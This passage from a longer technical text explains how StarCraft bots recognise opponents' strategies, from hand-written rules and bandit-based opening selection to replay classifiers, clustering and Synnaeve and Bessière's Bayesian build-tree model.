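3. If it has seen or inferred a citadel of Adun before 5:00, the opponent is going for Dark Templar, so build an Engineering Bay and turrets.

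The bot's scout enters the Protoss base at 2:20 and sees one gateway and an unfinished cybernetics core. The first Dragoon kills the scout at 3:10. The opponent then builds a citadel in a far corner of the base, followed by Templar Archives, and starts a second nexus at 5:04.

At 4:30 the first rule applies because the bot has seen only one Dragoon, and the bot spends 400 minerals on a second base. At 5:00 the second rule also applies, and the bot switches to defending against an attack that the first rule had just excluded. The third rule never applies. The first Dark Templar appears at about 5:10 and walks past the defenders into a base with no Engineering Bay.

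The threshold in the second rule caused some of the problem. The bot gives opposite labels to an opponent who starts the nexus in plain sight at 4:58 and one who starts it at 5:04, although the two are playing almost the same game. Moving the threshold to 5:15 would only shift the problem to other opponents. The rules also conflicted. The bot correctly observed few Dragoons and no nexus, but these point to different plans, so its behaviour depends on which rule comes first in the code or, as here, on which one applied last. It ended up spending resources on both responses.

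The dead scout matters more, because after 3:10 the bot's counts of gateways, Dragoons and nexuses were only what it had seen by then, yet the rules treated them as current. The third rule fails in the same way as the castle rule from Age of Empires II: it treats an unseen building as absent. A careful programmer can let each fact be true, false or unknown, but that raises the number of combinations of five facts from 32 to 243, most of which the programmer will never think about.

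A good human player would probably have suspected Dark Templar from the same sightings, since a single gateway and few Dragoons are familiar warning signs, but each rule checked only one clue. The programmer could add a rule for this combination, but would usually think to do so only after losing to Dark Templar.

Even a correct rule returns only a label, with no measure of how likely that label is to be right. The output is the same whether the rule is right 95% or 55% of the time, and it leaves out a small but dangerous chance of Dark Templar. Programmers can work around this by giving each clue a number of points and acting when the total is high enough, which amounts to a crude probability model with weights guessed by hand. The Bayesian models in later sections start from the same sightings and return a probability for each plan.

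Opponents can also exploit fixed responses. After the 2012 AIIDE competition, the winning bot, Skynet, played Bakuryu, a strong human Zerg player. Bakuryu ran a few Zerglings around inside Skynet's base while Skynet's Zealots and half its workers chased them. According to Ontañón and colleagues, this gave Bakuryu time to set up a second base. Rival programmers can even read a bot's thresholds, because the competition publishes every entry's source code afterwards.

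### Bots that hardly scouted

None of these rules does much for a bot that does not look. Cho, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Investigation of the Effect of “Fog of War” in the Prediction*, surveyed 16 bots from the early competitions and found that only six scouted:

| Scouting | Bots |
|---|---|
| None | AIUR, BTHAI, EvoBot, BotQ, Beast Jelly, Bigbrother, Cromulent, EISBot, Quorum, Undermind |
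| Mainly to disturb the opponent | Nova, Skynet, UAlbertaBot, ItayUndermind |
| With an Overlord (a slow Zerg flyer) | LSAI |
| To observe | SPAR |

"None" is probably too strict. Ontañón and colleagues' diagram of AIUR, drawn from its source code, includes both a scout manager and a spy manager, so Cho and colleagues may have counted only substantial scouting. SPAR, the one bot that scouted much like a human, also had a separate plan-recognition module.

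Cho and colleagues then measured how the fog of war affects hand-written rules. They sorted replays of Protoss against Protoss into three strategies (many gateways, Observers or Dark Templar) and applied expert-written rules that assume everything is visible. One rule gives the "three gate" label to a player with more than 15 Zealots. The percentages below show how often the rules named the right strategy, calculated from the published gaps between the rules and a learned classifier.

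| Games | Time | Rules, no fog | Rules, with fog | Always guessing the commonest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human against human | 250 s | 50% | 38% | 48% |
| Human against human | 500 s | 90% | 74% | 48% |
| Bot against bot | 250 s | 58% | 40% | 63% |
| Bot against bot | 500 s | 84% | 58% | 63% |

The fog-free scores make the rules look better than they are, because the correct answers also came from rules, applied to the complete record of each game. Under fog, at 250 seconds, when a warning would have been most useful, the rules did worse than always guessing the same strategy. In human games they caught up by 500 seconds and beat the classifier, which scored 67%. By then a human player's scout has probably seen the building that reveals the strategy, or the Dark Templar have arrived. In games between bots the rules never caught up. Cho and colleagues attribute this to most bots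 not looking at the enemy base again after their first scout.

They also had 49 games between humans and Xelnaga, a bot that always goes for Dark Templar and starts its citadel at about 200 seconds without hiding it. In those games 77% of the humans chose Observers, compared with 48% in games between humans. Most of Xelnaga's opponents had evidently seen the citadel and changed their plans.

### Choosing the next opening from past results

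A bot that recognises little during a game can still learn from the result. Since 2012 the AIIDE competition has let bots save files and read them in later games, and six of the ten entrants in 2012 used these files to choose strategies. Under the 2025 rules a bot can read its saved results only after every bot has played every other on the current map, so it has no saved results to use in the first round.

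UAlbertaBot used a formula called UCB, for upper confidence bound. It comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between finding the best machine and using it. Here the machines are openings. In the formula's standard form, each opening's score against a given opponent is

score = wins / n + √(2 ln N / n)

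where n is the number of games with that opening and N is the number of games with all of them. The bot plays the opening with the highest score. The first term favours openings that have won, and the second favours those it has seldom tried.

Take a Zerg bot with three openings, like the bot Overkill in *CIG 2018*, and invented results from 18 games against one opponent:

| Opening | Wins / games | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
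|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early spawning pool | 6 / 10 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| Second hatchery early | 3 / 6 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Second hatchery late | 0 / 2 | 0.00 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

The bot picks the late hatchery, which has never won, because two games are too few to rule it out. If the bot loses again, that opening's score falls to 1.40 and the bot switches to the early hatchery, whose score is now 1.49. As the bot plays more games, the bonuses shrink and the win rates determine its choice.

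The drawback is the number of games it takes. AIUR used a simpler method of the same sort, first choosing among its "moods" (overall styles of play) with equal probability and then favouring those that had worked. *AIIDE 2018 what AIUR learned* covers 93 recorded games against SAIDA in 2018. The bot found its best mood, the aggressive one, which won about 8% of 52 games, but it lost all 41 games it played with the other five moods.

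Like dynamic scripting, the method learns only from results. A bot may settle on a good counter to Dark Templar without identifying them, or on an opening that wins for reasons unrelated to strategy. In *CIG 2018 what Steamhammer learned*, Scott concluded that Steamhammer crashed so often at CIG 2018, another competition, because many opponents had learned to make it crash. A crash counts as a win for the opponent, so the openings that caused crashes scored well.

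Steamhammer's own prediction method records what the enemy did as well as who won. Before each game, it counts the plans it has recognised in past games against the same opponent, giving older games less weight. Suppose the opponent expanded three times and then rushed in the latest game. If each game counts half as much as the one after it, the rush has a weight of 1 and the expansions 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875, so the bot predicts another rush. With a factor of 0.9, it would predict an expansion, by 2.44 to 1. (The factors are invented.) The bot can choose an opening to counter the predicted plan after a single game, whereas with UCB it has to lose a few games first.

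The labels come from the same unreliable recogniser, but taking the most common label over many games removes occasional errors. Against SAIDA, the prediction was right in all 100 games, while the recogniser was right in 91. This works only if the opponent keeps using the same strategy. Microwave, another Zerg bot, kept switching strategies, and Steamhammer could not predict the switches.

Version 1.4.2 added a slower kind of learning about which counters won, according to *Steamhammer's version history*. For the 2021 competition, Scott also gave the bot hints about particular opponents. He picked a few promising builds for each and entered them in the bot's history as "fictional single winning games", according to GitHub's *Release 3.5.10*. These fictional wins act as a prior in a program that otherwise has no probabilities.

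### Strong scripted bots

SAIDA, which Steamhammer found so predictable, won the AIIDE competition in 2018. Eight developers at the Korean company Samsung SDS had started work on it that January. TeamSAIDA writes that the bot changes its strategy to fit the enemy's and gathers information with scouting units and ComSat Station scans. A readme on GitHub adds that the bot also adapts its mix of units to the enemy and uses a machine-learning model to choose when to attack. The team therefore treated strategy and attack timing as separate problems, and used learning for the timing, which depends on comparing two armies. MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout* treated the win as a sign that old-school methods could still succeed.

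SAIDA did not need to hide its opening. Steamhammer predicted the factory opening in every game and played its three anti-factory openings 36 times, but lost all 36 of those games.

PurpleWave, a mainly Protoss bot by Dan Gant, combined the two kinds of learning. In 2019 Gant told the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition that the bot detected when opponents built a spawning pool, when they expanded and whether they were rushing to advanced units, and used that history to choose its later strategies. Most of the bot was still rules. Gant had written in *PurpleWave Survey* two years earlier that rule-based bots were close to their limit, because programmers don't know everything a professional player knows and even professionals aren't conscious of all they know.

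Steamhammer has since moved partly in that direction. Version 4.0 introduced a learned evaluator of positions, at first only for Zerg against Zerg, and began using past games to predict when it would need defensive buildings. But Scott's page on *Steamhammer*, updated in October 2026 for that year's competition, still lists opening timing and abstract strategies among the long-term plans. According to the page, the version playing random factions plays better than its predecessor but has a lower rating, because rival bots have improved rapidly in recent months. Scott expects that AI coding is the reason. If so, writing and testing hundreds of special cases now takes much less work, though a person or program still has to think of them.

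## Turning recorded games into named strategies

A program that learns from recorded games needs a list of strategies the opponent might be following and many examples of each. One programmer chose Steamhammer's eight labels using his own judgement. Replays can provide the examples and, with some methods, the list.

### What a replay file contains

A replay file holds a match's starting conditions and both players' commands. StarCraft can rebuild the match from these because the same start and commands always produce the same game (Robertson and Watson, 2014, *An Improved Dataset and Extraction Process for Starcraft AI*). This keeps the files small, but they don't record what a player owned at a given moment.

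*A Data Mining Approach to Strategy Prediction* (Weber and Mateas, 2009) includes part of one game's commands. A Zerg player orders a hatchery at 2:25, a spawning pool at 2:54 and a Zergling at 4:10. The commands do not show how many minerals the player had, whether an enemy killed the worker on its way to build the hatchery, or whether the pool was still standing at ten minutes.

To recover the full state of a game, a researcher has to run the replay inside StarCraft and read the state through BWAPI. This takes much longer than reading the recorded commands alone, and it works only if the rules have not changed since the match. When a newer version of the game executes commands from an older one, the simulated match drifts further from the real one. Robertson and Watson found units that should not have existed in 3,751 of 7,660 replays, and discarded about 3,100 of those replays because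 more than 1% of the units were wrong. Weber and Mateas avoided the problem by reading the commands without running the games. Their collection includes games from versions that BWAPI does not support, according to *StarCraft Brood War Data Mining*, StarCraft AI's list of public replay collections.

But the commands alone don't show what the fog of war hid from the opponent. A command to build a citadel looks the same whether or not an enemy scout was watching. Robertson and Watson write that ignoring visibility makes predicting strategy "vastly easier", and that almost all earlier work had ignored it. The vectors that Weber and Mateas extracted include everything a player produced, whether or not the opponent saw it.

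### One list of times per player

Weber and Mateas wrote a program that downloaded 5,493 one-against-one replays from fan sites, most of them by professionals and top-ranked amateurs. The match-ups ranged from 542 games of Protoss against Protoss to 1,150 of Terran against Zerg. They turned each game into two lists of numbers, or feature vectors, one for each player. Every type of unit, building and upgrade has its own place in the list, and the number there is

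f(x) = the time at which the player first produced x, or 0 if the player has not produced x

A Protoss vector has 56 entries. One Zerg player's vector includes second hatchery 2:42, spawning pool 3:07, Zergling 4:23, lair 5:48, Hydralisk Den 12:52, and Queen 0:00, which means the player never made a Queen.

The vector records times, so an early citadel and a late one produce different vectors. Weber and Mateas plotted some of these times and found that Terran players facing Protoss mostly build their factory at about the same time, while Zerg players facing Terran vary more in when they build their spawning pool, because their strategies diverge at that point. An opponent can therefore infer more about the strategy from the pool's timing than from the factory's.

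The vector leaves out losses and most quantities, so a player with two Dark Templar and a player with eight can have the same entry. The zeros can also distort comparisons that subtract one vector from another. A game without a citadel (0:00) is then closer to a game with a citadel at 4:00 than to one with a citadel at 9:00, which is backwards if an early citadel is the sign of danger.

### Six labels and "unknown"

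Weber and Mateas wrote rules that gave each player one of six labels for their faction. The Protoss rules form a small tree based on which of four buildings the player constructed first after the basic ones and, for two of these, what followed. The last three columns show how often each label occurred against each opposing faction.

| Label | What decides it | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
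|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | second nexus | 22% | 31% | 46% |
| Standard | robotics facility, then observatory | 27% | 32% | 1% |
| Reaver | robotics facility, then support bay | 9% | 12% | 3% |
| Fast DT | citadel, then Templar Archives | 18% | 16% | 8% |
| Fast Legs | citadel, then faster Zealots | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Fast Air | stargate | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Unknown | none of the above | 22% | 7% | 12% |

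These percentages could serve directly as a prior. Before scouting, a Terran player could put the chance of fast Dark Templar at 16%, assuming the opponent plays like the players in the replays.

The rules are easy to check because each label corresponds to something that happened in the game, but they are crude. If a Protoss player starts a citadel at 3:50 and a second nexus at 4:00, then builds Templar Archives, the label is Fast DT. If the player starts the nexus ten seconds before the citadel instead, the label is Expand, although the Dark Templar arrive at nearly the same time.

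The "unknown" games probably differ systematically from the labelled ones. A player who attacks with Zealots and Dragoons from several gateways, and wins or loses before building anything more advanced, never reaches the labelled part of the tree. If many of the unknown games ended this way, the class contains the early attacks that an opponent most needs to recognise.

A model without an "unknown" class will misclassify those games. In the Protoss mirror match, 22 of 100 games are unknown. Suppose a scout finds three gateways and no advanced buildings, and that this happens (the likelihoods are invented) in 60% of the unknown games and 5% of the games in each named strategy. That gives 13.2 unknown games and 3.9 others, so the chance that the opponent is following none of the named strategies is 77%. A model with only the six named strategies would give Standard the highest probability,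 35% (27 of the 78 named games), and the player would prepare for an observatory.

### Guessing the label early

The labels become certain only once the deciding building exists. Weber and Mateas tested whether a program could guess them sooner, using four standard learning algorithms:

- J48 learns a decision tree, a series of questions such as whether the citadel came before a certain time.
- k-NN finds the recorded games most similar to the current one and copies their label.
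- NNge merges similar games with the same label into regions and picks the nearest region.
- LogitBoost adds up many simple rules, each chosen to correct the errors of those before it.

To simulate a game in progress at, say, five minutes, they set every time later than 5:00 to zero in both the training and test games. The algorithms therefore learned which early timings tend to come before each label. The scores below are precision, the share of guesses that were right, measured with ten-fold cross-validation. For each match-up, the table compares the best score among NNge, J48 and LogitBoost with the score of the state lattice, an older method.

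| Player and opponent | Commonest label | Learned, 5 min | Lattice, 5 min | Learned, 10 min | Lattice, 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss against Protoss | 27% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Protoss against Terran | 32% | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Protoss against Zerg | 46% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Zerg against Zerg | over 70% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| All nine pairings | | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.58 |

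Overall, NNge was best at five minutes and LogitBoost at ten. Always naming the most common strategy would score more than 0.70 in Zerg against Zerg, so the 0.83 there is a smaller improvement than the 0.68 for Protoss against Terran, which is more than twice what that method would score.

Weber and Mateas also applied the labelling rules to the shortened vectors. The rules eventually reached 100% accuracy because they had produced the labels, but the learned classifiers did better for about the first eight minutes. Weber and Mateas call this advantage "foresight". Hand-written rules lack it because they can only report a building that already exists.

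Classification accuracy at ten minutes is no help against Fast Dark Templar, which appear at about 5:10. At five minutes, with every building visible, the best classifier for the Protoss mirror match was wrong half the time. Even the slowest algorithm, k-NN, took about four milliseconds per guess, so speed was not a problem.

Weber later returned to the experiment with more than 1,000 replays. Towards Data Science's *Reproducible Research* describes a script that downloads the data and reruns the full experiment, so others can check the results or replace the labels.

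### State lattices

In a state lattice, each node is a set of buildings a player could have, and arrows lead to the sets the player can reach by adding one more building. Ponsen used one to divide Wargus games into the stages of dynamic scripting. Hsieh and Sun built lattices for StarCraft's three factions in 2008, in what Robertson and Watson believe was the first published work to extract data from StarCraft replays. Their lattices attached a probability to each step, learned from recorded games, according to *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (2012).

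In an invented example, 200 Protoss players have a gateway and a cybernetics core. Next, 90 build a robotics facility, 60 a second nexus and 50 a citadel, and 35 of those 50 then build Templar Archives. From the first node, the probability that the next building is a citadel is 50 / 200, or 25%. Once a scout has seen the citadel, the probability that Templar Archives come next is 35 / 50, or 70%.

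The lattice can predict which building comes next but not when, because a citadel at four minutes and a citadel at nine lead to the same node. It also divides the games among many nodes. Ten optional buildings allow up to 1,024 sets, minus those the tech tree rules out, and Weber and Mateas had only 1,139 games of Protoss against Terran. By ten minutes many players have probably reached a node that few others share, which may be why the lattice's precision barely rose between five and ten minutes and fell in some match-ups. For Terran against Zerg, it dropped from 0.86 to 0.60.

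If a scout misses even one building, such as the cybernetics core, the lattice starts from the wrong node and every later prediction is off. Weber and Mateas simulated failed scouting by setting random entries in the vectors to zero, although real fog of war doesn't hide buildings at random. The learned classifiers lost precision in proportion to the share of missing entries, while the lattice did no better than a random guess once 20% were missing. In another test, they shifted the times at random to imitate late scouting, and k-NN was the most robust.

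### Predicting when

Weber and Mateas also trained regression algorithms, which predict a number instead of a label, on the same vectors to estimate when a player would first produce a given item. The best, M5', builds a decision tree with a small formula at the end of each branch. For Zerg players facing Terran, its estimates were off by an average of 33 seconds for the lair and 39 seconds for the hive, the next upgrade. Always guessing the average hive time would have been off by 4 minutes 40 seconds.

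The Zergling speed upgrade was much harder to predict. M5' missed its timing by almost three and a half minutes, because players usually buy it in reaction to an aggressive opponent rather than at a planned time, and a player's own build order cannot show when the opponent will attack.

The errors would probably be larger in a live game. To predict when a player would start the lair, Weber and Mateas gave the algorithm everything the player had produced up to that moment, a cutoff that a program would not have during a game.

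### Letting the data set the boundary

The labelling rules depend on the order of events, so a ten-second difference can change a label. In *A Bayesian Model for Opening Prediction in RTS Games* (2011), Synnaeve and Bessière instead labelled their replays partly by clustering, which groups similar games. They used key features for the openings together with an algorithm called expectation-maximization. Someone still has to know that Templar Archives matter for a Dark Templar opening, but the algorithm determines what timing counts as early.

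In seven invented games, a Protoss player built Templar Archives at minutes 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11 and 12. We assume that the games come from two groups, early and late, and that the build times in each group follow a bell curve.

1. Guess a centre for each group, say 5 and 10 minutes, and assume that half the games belong to each. To keep the example short, the standard deviation stays at 1.5 minutes. The full algorithm re-estimates that too.
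2. For every game, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it belongs to each group. The game at 7 minutes comes out as 75% early. This is the expectation step.
3. Recalculate each group's centre as an average of all the games, weighted by those probabilities, and recalculate the groups' shares. The centres move to 5.4 and 10.6, and 53% of the games are now early. This is the maximization step.
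4. Go back to step 2 with the new values. The game at 7 minutes is now 92% early. After a few more rounds the numbers stop changing, and it ends up at about 96%.
5. Give each game the label of its more probable group, and have a person name the groups.

The algorithm splits the games into two groups without a hand-picked cut-off such as 8:00. It also gives the probability that a game belongs to each group, so a researcher can leave out a doubtful game or count it partly towards both. But the result depends on the starting guesses, and the algorithm will find two groups even if the times form only one. Synnaeve and Bessière later grouped whole armies with mixtures of bell curves in *A Dataset for StarCraft AI & an Example of Armies Clustering* (2012), and released 7,649 replays.

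Clustering can also produce the entire list of strategies. Krištofík, Malík and Kasáš, in *StarCraft strategy classification of a large human versus human game replay dataset* (2021), started from the 65,646 games in *STARDATA* (2017) and kept the 34,111 valid one-against-one games under 15 minutes long. They used k-means, which works in similar rounds but assigns each game wholly to the nearest group. It found ten groups for Protoss against Terran, including a Dark Templar rush group of 427 games, without being given any predefined strategies.

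Two of their choices make the groups less useful for early warning. The algorithm compared the order in which players constructed buildings, not the times, so it treated a Templar Archives built fourth at five minutes the same as one built fourth at nine. It also compared the units players used most over the whole match, including those that appeared long after the opening. One of the groups for Protoss against Zerg mixes Zealots with Dragoons, High Templar and Dark Templar, so it would not help a Zerg player choose a defence.

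### How many strategies, and for how long

Krištofík and colleagues chose ten groups for each faction in each match-up, or 90 in all, after trying different numbers and inspecting the results. They wanted the groups to be diverse and to contain enough games, but no number fully satisfies both aims.

With too few labels, dangerous strategies get the same label as harmless ones. Nearly a third of Weber and Mateas's Protoss players facing Terran were labelled Expand, and any who followed the nexus with Dark Templar share that label with those who followed it with Observers. A Terran player who assumes the label means safety could have no detector when Dark Templar arrive.

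With too many labels, each has very few examples. Even with six, Fast Air accounts for only 1% of the 1,139 games against Terran, or about 11 games, and an algorithm trained on so few may learn the habits of those players instead of the strategy. Čertický, Sarnovský and Varga count more than 180 variations of typical StarCraft strategies in *Use of Machine Learning Techniques in Real-time Strategy Games* (2018). Dividing one match-up's replays among that many labels would leave most of them with a handful of games.

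In *Predicting Player Strategies in Real Time Strategy Games*, a student group at Aalborg University (Frandsen, Hansen and colleagues, 2010) used quality threshold clustering. With this method, the researcher decides how different two games in the same group may be, and that limit determines the number of groups. The students objected to expert labels because strategies change. Developers release patches that weaken a dominant strategy, as Blizzard had just done in StarCraft II, and competitive players find new ones in response.

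Some parts of a model should go out of date faster than others. The share of players who choose Dark Templar can change within a season, as opponents learn to expect them. The earliest possible time for a Dark Templar depends on prices and construction times, so it changes only when a patch changes them. A programmer could therefore re-estimate the priors often from recent games and keep using older games to learn the timings.

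Recent StarCraft II games are easy to find. *SC2EGSet* (2022) contains 17,930 from tournaments since 2016, and *SC2Tools* (Białecki and colleagues, 2026) provides tools for working with such files. However, *Discovering Meaningful Labelings for RTS Game Replays via Replay Embeddings* (2020) notes that replays usually lack labels, and proposes a way to find them automatically. Without labels, each new collection requires more expert work or another round of clustering.

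### A separate detector for each strategy

Čertický and colleagues tried to make the list easier to extend. They wanted to study strategies that other researchers often overlook, but no suitable labelled data existed, so they made their own. They collected 2,961 replays of matches between bots, watched games in a viewer and marked the periods when a player was following one of four strategies: a cannon rush, a Zergling rush, and openings with two or three gateways. In a cannon rush, a Protoss player attacks by building defensive cannons in or near the enemy base.

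They then trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each strategy, using 17,778 snapshots from 108 replays. A programmer can add a fifth strategy by training one more classifier, without changing the others. All four classifiers can also return no, so an unfamiliar strategy need not be mislabeled as one of the four.

Gradient boosting, which adds up many small rules as LogitBoost does, did best overall. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of snapshots with the strategy for which an alarm went off.

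| Strategy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cannon rush | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Zergling rush | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Two gateways | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Three gateways | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The cannon rush, the most unusual of the four strategies, was the hardest to detect. About a quarter of the classifier's cannon-rush detections were false, and it missed about a quarter of the cannon-rush snapshots. The scores for the other three may be too high, because Čertický and colleagues may have put snapshots from the same game in both the training and the test data when they cross-validated.

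The classifiers also had more information than an opponent would. The training data came from complete recordings, without fog, and the expert marked a strategy as present only while it was under way. One input to the classifiers was whether the player's attack units were near the enemy base, and by then the defender can usually see them too.

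## Inferring the build tree from sightings and the clock

Weber and Mateas's classifiers return one label for a player's strategy and need a complete record of what the player has produced. Synnaeve and Bessière designed their 2011 model for use during a game, when a program has only the time and a few sightings. It uses the buildings a scout has seen and the number of seconds since the game began to compute a probability for every build tree the opponent might have, including trees with buildings nobody has seen.

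### Plan recognition and Bayesian programming

Plan recognition means working out what people are trying to do from what they have done so far. Synnaeve and Bessière study the "keyhole" version, in which the observer watches without interfering. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman published a Bayesian model of plan recognition in 1993. In 1998, David Albrecht, Ingrid Zukerman and Ann Nicholson used a related method to predict players' current goals, next actions and next locations in an online dungeon game. Weber and Mateas thought the main difficulty with such models was finding the right structure, which means deciding which variables depend on which others.

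Synnaeve and Bessière wrote their model as a Bayesian program, a standard way to set out any Bayesian model. The modeler lists the variables, splits their joint probability into simpler factors, chooses a form for each factor, such as a table or a bell curve, and learns the factors' parameters from data. To answer a question with the model, a user sorts the variables into the known, the wanted and the rest, then adds up the probabilities over every possible value of the rest.

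Bessière had already helped apply this method to a first-person shooter in *Teaching Bayesian Behaviours to Video Game Characters* (2004). The program chose a computer character's next behaviour, which programmers often do with a finite state machine, and could learn by imitating a player.

### The variables and the joint distribution

The build-tree model has four kinds of variable:

| Variable | Possible values | Meaning |
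|---|---|---|
| BuildTree | any build tree on the model's list | what the opponent has constructed so far |
| T | whole seconds | the time since the game began |
| O₁ to O_N | 0 or 1 each | whether the player has seen each type of building |
| λ | 0 or 1 | whether the build tree fits the sightings |

Once the player has seen a building, such as a citadel, its O stays at 1 even if the player's army destroys it, so the model tracks what the opponent has built rather than what is still standing.

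Synnaeve and Bessière took their list of build trees from about 3,000 replays per faction. The game's rules allow roughly 500 to 1,600 trees per faction even without duplicate buildings, but many of these are absurd in a competitive match and never occurred in the replays. Synnaeve and Bessière kept the trees that did occur, allowing for extra copies of the buildings players repeat, such as gateways, pylons and nexuses. This gave 810 trees for Terran, 346 for Protoss and 261 for Zerg.

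The joint distribution has four factors:

P(T, BuildTree, O₁…O_N, λ) = P(T | BuildTree) × P(BuildTree) × P(λ | BuildTree, O₁…O_N) × P(O₁…O_N)

- P(T | BuildTree) is a bell curve for each tree, centred on the average time at which players in the replays reached it.
- P(BuildTree) is the prior. Synnaeve and Bessière made it uniform, so every tree starts with the same probability.
- P(λ = 1 | BuildTree, O₁…O_N) is 1 if the tree contains every building the player has seen, and 0 otherwise.
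- P(O₁…O_N) is also uniform, which means that the model treats every combination of sightings as equally likely in advance.

The variable λ is the only link between the sightings and the build tree. Synnaeve and Bessière used a yes-or-no test where a textbook model would have an observation model, so they did not have to describe where the scout went or how reliably it observed.

### The posterior

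A player wants the probability of each build tree, given the time t and the sightings o. To get it, the program sets λ to 1, which restricts the answer to trees that fit the sightings, and divides the joint probability of each tree by the total for all trees. P(O₁…O_N) is the same for every tree, so it cancels. What is left is

P(tree | t, o, λ = 1) = P(t | tree) × P(tree) / (sum of the same product over all trees that fit)

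for any tree that contains everything seen, and 0 for any other. With a uniform prior, P(tree) cancels as well. The program then only has to discard the trees that lack a sighted building, read off the height of each remaining bell curve at the current time, and divide by the total.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a Protoss opponent has one of three build trees, with a uniform prior. Tree A is a pylon, a gateway and a cybernetics core, which players reach at 240 seconds on average. Tree B adds a citadel to tree A, at an average of 300 seconds, and tree C adds a robotics facility instead, at 310 seconds. The times for each tree have a standard deviation of 30 seconds.

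The scout has seen only the core. The core implies the gateway and the pylon, so all three trees fit. A curve's height relative to its peak is exp(−(t − mean)² / (2 × 30²)). For tree B at 240 seconds, that is exp(−60² / 1800) = exp(−2) ≈ 0.14.

| Tree | Height at 240 s | Posterior at 240 s | Height at 300 s | Posterior at 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: core | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| B: core and citadel | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
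| C: core and robotics facility | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

At four minutes, the probability that the opponent has a hidden technology, either B or C, is 17%. At five minutes it is 93%, although the scout saw nothing new in that minute. The probability rose only because of the time, since few players still have only a core at five minutes.

At five minutes, B and C are almost equally likely, so the player cannot infer from the time alone which branch the opponent took. If the scout now sees a citadel, trees A and C drop to zero probability and B rises to 100%. The full model would spread the probability over all the trees that contain a citadel, each with its own curve.

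### Learning the curves

Each curve needs a mean and a standard deviation. With data from only one player, a naive fit would set the mean to that player's time and the standard deviation to zero, so the model would give the tree zero probability one second earlier or later. Synnaeve and Bessière therefore start every curve with a large variance, which shrinks as replays are added. The order of the replays does not affect the result.

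Rare trees keep wider curves than common ones, as a simplified version of the method with invented numbers shows. Suppose every tree starts with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, weighted as if it came from five games. After one real game, the variance is 5 × 60² / 6 = 3,000, so the standard deviation is 55 seconds. After 100 games whose own standard deviation is 30 seconds, the variance is (5 × 60² + 100 × 30²) / 105, or about 1,029, and the standard deviation is 32 seconds.

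A player who constructs a dozen buildings passes through about a dozen build trees, so three thousand replays supply tens of thousands of arrival times, although most of them are for common trees.

The model is generative. It describes how a build tree produces what a player observes, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the tree from those observations. Synnaeve and Bessière chose this design partly because generative models tend to need fewer examples than classifiers, which learn to separate the labels directly. They also needed no labelled replays, since the trees come directly from the games.

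### How well it fills in the gaps

Synnaeve and Bessière tested the model on 8,806 replays of highly skilled players, about 1,000 for each match-up and faction. They trained it on 90% of the games and tested it on the rest. To imitate the fog of war, they randomly deleted between 0% and 80% of the sightings.

They measured the error as the number of buildings in one tree but not in the other. If the model's best guess is tree B and the opponent has tree A, the error is 1. If the opponent has tree C, the error is 2, one for the citadel the opponent doesn't have and one for the robotics facility missing from the guess. The table shows averages for the model's most probable tree. The last three columns show how many buildings ahead this guess stayed within one, two or three errors of what the opponent had.

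| Sightings deleted | Error in the current tree | Buildings ahead, 1 error allowed | 2 errors allowed | 3 errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.535 | 1.19 | 2.76 | 3.64 |
| 30% | 0.670 | 0.75 | 2.06 | 2.53 |
| 50% | 0.816 | 0.49 | 1.70 | 1.97 |
| 80% | 1.134 | 0.16 | 1.14 | 1.28 |

The model is good at inferring an opponent's current build tree. With four fifths of the sightings removed, its best guess was off by little more than one building on average. It can do this because any advanced building that remains in the data implies its prerequisites, and the clock shows roughly how far along a typical player would be.

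Terran build trees were the hardest to infer. With 10% of the sightings deleted, the average error was 1.04 buildings for Terran against Terran and 0.34 for Protoss against Terran. The longer list of Terran trees is probably one reason.

Randomly deleting sightings is an easier test than real fog of war, though. Suppose the opponent has three advanced buildings in a far corner. If each sighting has an 80% chance of being deleted, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. In a real game, if the scout dies before those buildings go up, the chance of seeing any of them is zero. The error measure also weights every building equally, so missing a second pylon counts as much as missing the Templar Archives.

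The forecasts are weaker than they look. A program that knew the opponent's current tree exactly and always predicted no change would score 1, 2 and 3 in the last three columns, because each new building would add one error to its guess. With no sightings deleted, the model does only a little better, at 1.19, 2.76 and 3.64. With 30% deleted, it scores below that program in two of the three columns, though a program playing under fog would not know the current tree exactly either.

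Synnaeve and Bessière give more favourable figures in their own summary, where the model predicts almost four buildings ahead with one error allowed, and about three when 30% of the sightings are missing. These figures use a different measure, which weights the error of every possible tree by its probability, and they are hard to reconcile with the other results. A tree within one building of what the opponent will have four buildings from now must be at least three buildings away from what the opponent has now, but the weighted error for the current tree is only 0.87. The same probabilities can hardly produce both numbers, so the scores for the best guess are safer to rely on.

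On an ordinary processor of the time, the model learned from about 1,000 replays in 0.1 seconds and answered a question in about 0.01 seconds, using 3 MB of memory. The answer time would fit within the 55 milliseconds per frame that the AIIDE competition allows today.

*Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (2017) calls the results robust even with 30% noise, but points out that such predictions do not directly determine what a bot should produce. Synnaeve and Bessière had several uses in mind besides a competition bot. A commentator could show the audience the probability of each strategy, as poker broadcasts show the odds of each hand. A commercial game opponent that cheats could run the model on complete information to adapt to the human player. Synnaeve's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Models for Video Games* (2012), gives "fun to play against" as one of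 the aims of such work.

### Adding the opening

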